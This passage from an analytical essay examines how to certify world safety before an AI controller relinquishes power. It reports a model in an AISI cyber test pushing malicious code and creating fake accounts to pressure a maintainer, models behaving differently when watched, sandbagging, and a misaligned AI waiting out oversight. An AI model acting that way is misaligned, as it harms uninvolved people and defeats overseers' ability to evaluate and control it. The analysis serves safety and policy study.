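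Attacks probably vary in the same way. Suppose that each layer misses 90 percent of the most ingenious attacks, which make up 5 percent of the total, and only 0.5 percent of the rest. Each layer then misses about 5 percent of all attacks. If two layers failed independently, both would miss the same attack 0.25 percent of the time. In this example, both miss it about 4 percent of the time, because nearly all their failures come from the same ingenious attacks. Tests with ordinary attackers would not reveal the problem.

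The list of routes may also be incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the probability that an assumption is true and, to be conservative, counting every case in which it is false as a failure. Suppose a certifier has shown that the known routes carry a total risk of 1 percent a year, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the list is missing something important. The conservative estimate is then

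0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percent, most of it from routes that nobody has identified. Improving the known defenses further would barely reduce it. This is a harsh way to count, since a route that nobody has noticed may also be one that no attacker uses. It does show that beyond a certain point, searching for new routes is worth more than strengthening the defenses on old ones.

### What ten quiet years prove

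A long record without catastrophe has the advantage of covering unknown routes as well as known ones. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians exclude a value of *p* at 95 percent confidence if it would have given such a record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest risk they cannot exclude after *n* quiet years is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

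| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

Ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of one in four every year. The world would have to go about 3,000 years without one to rule out a yearly risk of one in 1,000. These figures hold only if the risk stays constant, but the AI systems of the tenth year would have little in common with those of the first. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, anyone alive to check the record will find that it has not happened, however high the risk was.

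Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about how reliable a system is and then watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀. The observer should put the chance of a further period *t* without failure at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Such an observer would therefore see only a 50 percent chance of another failure-free period as long as the last. After ten years without a failure, the observer would give the world a 9 percent chance of a hundred more.

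Regulators ask that critical systems on civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. On this reasoning, an observer would need to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have even odds of seeing another billion. Airlines can collect hours faster by flying thousands of aircraft at once, but there is only one world to observe.

An observer who is already confident needs less evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median of a million hours before failure but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. A certifier's verdict based on a short quiet period would likewise rest mostly on prior opinion.

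A record of past successes doesn't supply that confidence either. If a method has worked every time in *n* attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to work next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a certification method that had been right five times out of five, that is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record of this kind with a long failure-free test raises confidence only modestly. They concluded that better statistics cannot make up for the shortage of evidence.

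They also warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not show how reliable it will be in another. Similarly, a period with few incidents under a controller's restrictions does not show what would happen without them. British guidelines for nuclear plants responded to such uncertainty by barring analyses from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A certifier could similarly limit how reliable any single defense is assumed to be.

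### Drills, red teams and near misses

Tests produce evidence much faster than waiting does. The calculation that calls for 3,000 quiet years also calls for 3,000 independent trials without a failure, but testers might complete those in months. Red teams, groups authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can also try attacks that no criminal has yet attempted. But the trials only show how often a particular defense fails against particular attackers. The certifier still has to judge how often such a failure would lead to catastrophe.

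The results also depend on how hard the attackers try. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same AI monitor missed at most 0.5 percent of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23 percent when the testers prepared their attacks better.

Progress in drills tends to slow down. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system, whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew about twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. If the first year of drills halved the number of successful attacks, a certifier should not expect the second year to halve that number again.

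Near misses are real events that could have ended much worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had one in July 2026 while testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs.

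That is about 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for such tests is probably between about 11 and 35 percent. Few records of real-world harm give such a direct estimate, but this estimate applies only to one model, without its usual cyber safeguards, on one kind of task.

Counting near misses does not, on its own, tighten the limit that years without a catastrophe put on the risk of one. Suppose 20 near misses happen every year for ten years and none becomes a catastrophe. From those 200 harmless cases, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any one near miss becoming a catastrophe is at most about 1.5 percent. But with 20 near misses a year, the yearly risk could still be as high as 26 percent, the same limit that ten years without a catastrophe give when near misses aren't counted.

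Near misses become useful when investigators find out how close each came to causing harm. If most of the 200 incidents were stopped only at the last layer of defense, the world has been lucky. If the earliest layer stopped nearly all of them, the later layers are mostly untested, but the danger is probably smaller. A certifier should therefore ask which defenses failed in each incident, which one held, and whether it held by design or by chance.

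Drills can cause incidents, as the AISI case shows. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered the tests' design before resuming most of its work in October. Anyone who tests the world's defenses with capable AI attackers will need similar precautions.

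### How good are expert forecasts?

Someone has to estimate what records and tests leave open, usually a panel of experts. Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

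| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
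| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, yet two of his five formal forecasts were much too low. He says he made his early errors partly because he assumed a recent acceleration would fade.

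These forecasts are about what AI can do, so they do not directly show how well people predict the strength of defenses. Experts who underestimate AI may underestimate both the defenses it will build and the attacks it will enable. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. If organizations are slow to adopt AI, hospitals and water companies may also be slow to adopt AI defenses, while attackers can use a new model on the day they get it. A certifier should probably assume that attackers will be stronger than the median expert predicts.

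AI forecasters are becoming an alternative to human panels. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was far from statistically significant (*P* = 0.935). A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the best ten. Combining many weak judgments can produce a poor one, which is a reason not to add weak indicators to an index just because data exist for them.

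A certifier most needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be in the years after the controller leaves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which already equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. This forecast is also nearly impossible to score, because the controller will either leave or stay, and only one of those futures can be observed.

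Very small probabilities are hard to score in any case. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who puts it at 1 percent loses on average only

(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

points per question compared with one who gets it exactly right. An error that could decide whether handover is safe would be invisible in the forecaster's record. Panels are more useful for questions that will soon have answers, such as how many hospitals a red team will break into next year. Experts who do well on those questions have earned some trust on the rest, though not proof that their judgment extends to catastrophes.

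### Indicators that become targets

Once handover depends on an indicator, people have a reason to change the number without changing what it is supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, a DNA supplier could learn to recognize inspectors' test orders and screen those carefully while letting others through.

A controller trying to stay in control could make the figures look worse, for instance by delaying warnings about software flaws. Data from companies or the controller should be checked before it is used. The framework by Gandhi and colleagues lets officials assess their own country by questionnaire, which is reasonable for planning but would be dangerous for certifying that the world is safe.

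Some indicators are hard to fake because the easiest way to meet the target is to do the work. A government that buys 500 million respirators only to satisfy an inspector still has a stockpile it can use, provided the inspector checks that the respirators are usable. A written emergency plan is easier to fake because it costs almost nothing to produce and may never be put into practice.

A certifier can also keep some measures secret and compare them with the published ones. Suppose suppliers catch 95 percent of dangerous orders in announced tests but only 70 percent in secret ones. The 25-percentage-point gap shows how much the announced tests overstate their screening. If the gap widens each year while the announced figure improves, suppliers are getting better at passing announced tests without getting much better at screening.

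### When AI systems suspect a test

AI systems can distort tests of themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news story on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

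A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for behavior that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. In its automated audits, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for awareness in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior.

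Test awareness could hide much of a model's misbehavior. A model might misbehave in 20 percent of cases when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected 90 percent of tests, evaluators would see misbehavior in only 2 percent of them, a tenth of the true rate. A newer model that was better at spotting tests would look safer even if nothing else had changed.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which investigated the July incident, both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The danger has fallen if the cause is better training. If the models behave better because they know they are being tested, evaluators have become worse at detecting the danger.

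Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, reran the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

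Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is most dangerous for a certifier when AI plays the attacker in tests of other defenses, because it would make those defenses look stronger than they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It also recommends retraining openly downloadable models to cause harm, to find out the worst they could do. A certifier could require red teams to train their models to attack as well as possible, and could rely more on measurements in which no AI takes part, such as how much clean air a classroom gets.

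### Taking the controller's systems away

Even honestly run tests can mislead if the controller is supplying the defenses. Suppose its AI finds most of the world's software flaws, its laboratories sequence most of the wastewater samples, and its staff run the emergency network. The indicators would look excellent while the controller was there but could fall sharply after it left.

Dependence on outside suppliers has already harmed Australia on a smaller scale. Gandhi and colleagues recall that in 2021, during the pandemic, Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days and disrupted public health messages. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines, police and telecommunications, and cost more than 1 billion Australian dollars. Simons and colleagues write more generally that when a technology becomes part of critical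 infrastructure, society becomes more susceptible to its failure.

The direct way to measure this dependence is to withdraw the controller's systems for a trial period and see what changes. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the design below is an inference from how engineers and doctors test other things.

The trial's organizers would first list everything the controller supplies, including models, computing power, data, money and trained staff. Some of it, such as the chip register, could pass to ordinary institutions at handover, and should keep running during the trial under its new owner. The organizers would switch off everything that would disappear at handover. The organizers should be independent of the controller, because a botched withdrawal would give the controller an argument for staying.

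They could then randomly assign hospitals, water companies and laboratories to keep or lose the controller's support, and send the same red teams against both groups without warning. If, for example, the red teams broke into 5 of the 50 organizations that kept support and 15 of the 50 that lost it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and it would show that much of the measured resilience depended on the controller's support.

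Random assignment would miss protection that everyone shares. If the controller's AI finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maker repairs it, organizations without support also benefit. To measure this, the organizers would have to stop the AI's search for flaws, at least in some programs, and see whether anyone else takes it over.

The trial also has to last long enough for existing protection to wear off. Suppose people introduce 500 serious flaws a month into critical software, and without the controller, defenders can find and repair only 300. A month after withdrawal there would be 200 additional flaws, which a red team might not notice, but after a year there would be 2,400. Medicine stocks, trained staff and spare parts also run down slowly, so the slowest of these should determine the length of the trial.

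The absence of a catastrophe during the trial would be very weak evidence of safety, since one quiet year excludes only a yearly risk above 95 percent. It is more useful to measure how detection times, repair times and red-team success change after the systems are switched off. If these stay level, the organizers can extend the trial to more regions and services. Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers gaining confidence this way, by making small changes and running each one long enough to produce a convincing record. They add that reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to bear it, so the organizers would have to recheck the whole system at every step.

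The finality of a real handover is very hard to reproduce in a trial, because the controller would stand ready to switch its systems back on if something went wrong, and attackers would know it. Criminals might hold back for fear of provoking its return, and a misaligned AI system capable of planning ahead could wait until the controller had no systems left to switch back on.

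## Why might a world certified as stable stop being stable?

Even a successful trial withdrawal shows only that the world was stable during the trial. A correct verdict could become false within a year because attackers improve, an assumption behind many defenses turns out to be wrong, or the defenses wear out. Handover can also make the verdict false, because it changes the conditions under which the certifier measured stability.

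### Attackers improve

The research organization METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. In a year, that rate multiplies the time horizon by

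2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

If a certifier takes a year to assess defenses, attackers could by then have AI that handles tasks ten times as long as their AI could handle when the assessment began.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent error would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that would shift the date when AI reaches a given level by only about four months.

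The meaning of a tenfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and attackers may improve at a different rate. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months on hacking tasks for models released since 2024. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow at each rate.

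| Time since the assessment | Doubling every 3.6 months (mostly software) | Doubling every 5.7 months (hacking) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 19 times |

Success against a particular defense can change more abruptly than these figures suggest. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while two later OpenAI models did so in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, with a median time of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times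 out of 12, with a median of 15.4 hours. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. A certifier who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successful attacks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models in its test ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave them a head start. So the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

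Active defenders might have stopped the attacks, but only if they noticed them in time. Even defenders who met Healey and Jain's goal of detecting intruders within 24 hours would often be too late to stop an attack that takes 15 hours.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, also found a sharp but less complete improvement. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

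A model's chance of completing a long attack can rise quickly from very low to very high as it becomes more reliable at each step, because every step has to work. In an invented example with 32 steps, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time finishes the whole attack 3 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step it finishes 38 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 97 percent of the time.

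A certifier would therefore get an earlier warning by recording how far attackers get as well as how often they finish. The Last Ones, an older and weaker AISI network, has 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that couldn't get past the first step.

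### Many defenses can rest on one assumption

Software updates, bank transfers and emergency orders all depend on cryptography, and so would the authorization signals that could keep robots under human control. Most cryptography relies on mathematical problems that people assume are too hard to solve. If that assumption is wrong, defenses that a certifier might have counted as separate could all fail together.

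AI is now good enough at mathematics to test such assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The next findings, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on December 5, were more serious. While testing unreleased models, the companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics.

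US security agencies had taken a similar view on December 2. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026), but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new methods faster. Outside experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly.

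The joint statement adds that the weaknesses "have always existed". If a certifier had declared the world safe in 2025, that finding would have relied partly on a false assumption, which repair times, screening rates and breach counts would not have revealed. The weaknesses could be found once someone became skilled enough, and an attacker who found them first would have had strong reason to keep them secret.

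A small chance of such a failure can outweigh everything else in a risk estimate. The five independent layers in the earlier example, each failing 5 percent of the time, all fail together about once in three million years. Now suppose that they share an assumption with a 1 percent chance of failing in any year (an invented figure). The yearly risk becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.01,

or about 32,000 times as high. Adding a sixth layer that relied on the same assumption would make almost no difference. Formal verification wouldn't help either, because a verified program can still use a weak cipher.

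A certifier can at least measure how quickly organizations could replace an encryption method that fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this agility as the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more money and engineers than a typical hospital, had planned to take several years to replace the cryptography in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A certifier could run a drill to time how long a random sample of hospitals, banks and power companies take to switch to a different algorithm. But switching doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decode later.

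Judging how bad a particular discovery is would be much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. That is sensible, since publication could help attackers, but governments without access have to take the companies' and the US government's word that the danger is not immediate. A certifier would need an advance agreement on who may see such findings.

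The same discoveries could eventually make cryptography more trustworthy. Cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world is already moving to new methods and can find out which ones withstand attack. He adds that we benefit only if AI doesn't undermine all the hard mathematical problems cryptography relies on at once.

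### Defenses wear out

A defense can also lapse without any new attack if people stop paying for it. In 2006, worried about avian flu, California set out to buy three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, 50 million N95 respirators and 2,400 portable ventilators. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state cut off the money to store and maintain them. The Los Angeles Times and the nonprofit newsroom Reveal reported in March 2020, as COVID-19 patients were filling hospitals, that the cut had saved no more than $5.8 million a year. The state still had about 21 million respirators. They had expired, but health officials judged that many would still work.

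An inspector who visited California's warehouses before 2011 would have seen an impressive stockpile, but would have had to look at the budget to learn about the coming cut. Suppose a country holds 500 million respirators, evenly spread in age, that each last five years. It has to buy 100 million a year to maintain the stockpile, and if it stops buying, the whole stockpile will expire within five years. Trained staff also have to be replaced, though they are harder to count. If 15 percent of an emergency team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 44 percent of the team remains after five years.

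Defenses wear out, and their upkeep is harder to fund when they work. Legislators look for savings in years when nothing has happened, and a defensively stable world should have many such years. A controller might have insisted on the spending, but it can't after handover. Wear is slow and mostly visible, though, unlike a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a hidden mathematical flaw, so yearly inspections would catch most of it if they were funded.

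### What handover itself changes

When a controller leaves, more people can build and use advanced AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting who has a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They urge societies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

How long defenders have to do this depends partly on how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities as of October 2026, and four months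 for overall ability as of May.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent jumps. The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the newest frontier models. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

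Four to seven months is enough time for some defenses and far too little for others.

| Defense | Time needed | Within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a serious software flaw (median) | 37 days | Yes |
| Developing a vaccine, under the G7 goal | 100 days | Yes, if countries meet the goal |
| Authorizing the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines | About 330 days | No |
| Replacing cryptography, under Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier plans | Several years | No |
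| Vaccinating low-income countries against COVID-19 | More than two years | No |

The comparison is rough for vaccines, because AISI measured the lag in hacking capabilities and many of the riskiest biological AI tools are already open. But it suggests that defenders have to start on the slowest defenses before a dangerous capability appears.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy around this interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She starts from the fact that the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. Governments can therefore hope to monitor the frontier, but they can't keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, out of reach for long. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for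 a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would be under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

Toner concludes that society should use the buffer to prepare, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment, screening DNA orders and giving infrastructure companies better security tools. She favors lengthening it by modestly delaying the release of the most capable models and by better forecasting which dangers are coming. She concedes that the buffer could be too short if progress is very fast or several new threats arrive together.

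Her argument supports a handover condition based on resilience, since it implies that a controller can't hold back misuse indefinitely without becoming more and more intrusive. But it also shows how a certifier could be misled. A controller that restricts releases can lengthen the buffer to several years, and defenders may look well prepared because they have had so long to adapt. Once the restrictions end, the buffer could shrink to a few months, and defenders who had always kept up would start to fall behind. A certifier should therefore ask whether defenders can adapt in the time they will have after handover.

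Nobody can recall open-weight models that people downloaded while a certificate was valid, even if the certifier can withdraw the certificate. AISI points out that users can also remove these models' safeguards.

Governments, too, will behave differently once the controller is gone. In the paper Toner was answering, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI, by hacking its data centers or even bombing them. This deterrent works only while data centers are vulnerable. A country that secures its data centers against rogue AI also secures them against its rivals, who may respond by building more AI of their own or striking before the work is finished.

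New defenses can lead an adversary to build new weapons. Nobody has yet observed this with AI, but it has happened with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, partly because each expected the other to answer new defenses with more missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defenses. A certifier who scored each country's defenses separately would count new missile defenses as an improvement and miss the weapons that followed.

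### When the same progress helps defenders

Defenders can use better AI too. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they also argued AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is testing frontier models in its own cyber defense.

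Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. The article also quotes a critic who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

The hospital's slowness matters more than which side has the better model. Let *L* be the number of months between defenders and attackers getting a model of a given ability, *M* the number of months defenders need to turn that model's help into working protection, and *d* the doubling time of AI capability. At any moment, attackers are using AI that is *L* months old, while the defenses in place come from AI that is *M* months old. The defenders' AI is then ahead by a factor of

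2^((*L* − *M*)/*d*).

With a lag of six months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a software company that needs one month to act has protection built with AI about 2.6 times as capable as the attackers', as measured by time horizon. A hospital that needs a year has defenses built with AI only about a third as capable as the attackers'. If progress became twice as fast, the company's advantage would grow to nearly sevenfold and the hospital's disadvantage to tenfold. The formula assumes that equally capable AI favors neither side, which may be wrong in biology.

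So defenders gain from the same progress when *M* is smaller than *L*, that is, when they get new models first and act on them before attackers catch up. The gain lasts only if they remove old weaknesses faster than they add new ones. Protection also has to reach the people who need it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

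*L* can also be zero or less. A government that develops its own frontier models doesn't have to wait for an open-weight copy, and if the newest model goes rogue, nobody else may have anything as capable. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for a similar reason, noting that people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Defenders against a misaligned frontier system would have to rely on protection that doesn't depend on having the better AI, such as power stations that people can shut down by hand.

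## How could the handover condition be written?

A finding of defensive stability can be wrong, or it can be right at first and later stop being true. People who write a handover condition must therefore set the thresholds and also decide who applies them, what happens when the evidence is unclear, and whether the handover can be reversed.

### What earlier treaties offer

None of the treaties Finke reviewed sets criteria for ending once it has succeeded. Instead, they set a duration or let members leave, often on the ground that "extraordinary events" have endangered a member's supreme interests.

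| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gives notice | Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognize |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but members accuse one another of violations |
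| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | No end date | Nobody has left |
| New START, on nuclear weapons (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Finke grades each type of exit condition on accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. Sovereignty means that a state can still get out if it changes its mind about the risks, and precedent means that a similar condition has worked before. Sovereignty matters because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and Finke assumes that a state that cheats would lose little except its reputation.

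| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
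| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments. The medium grade for verifying preparedness seems too high, given how poorly preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 deaths. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

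This order affects the result. Suppose that high counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0, and that the tests have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order (these numbers are invented). Preparedness then scores 13 and a fixed date scores 9. If accuracy and verifiability swap weights, the date scores 13 and preparedness 11. Governments that deeply distrust one another might well prefer the second set of weights.

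The condition also has to define preparedness as a question that somebody can answer. Members could ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe is over the next 25 years, though Finke expects some governments to reject the answer because they weigh the dangers differently or are more or less cautious than the experts. Narrower questions might be easier to accept, such as whether researchers have solved a specified list of technical problems.

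Even narrow questions need careful wording. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat an AI system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The system would have met a condition that required it only to withstand the first 3,000 hours of testing.

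### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends leaving the choice of conditions until later. The agreement would run for five years, during which its members would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member may leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur.

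The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The first years would also show how the restrictions affect safety research.

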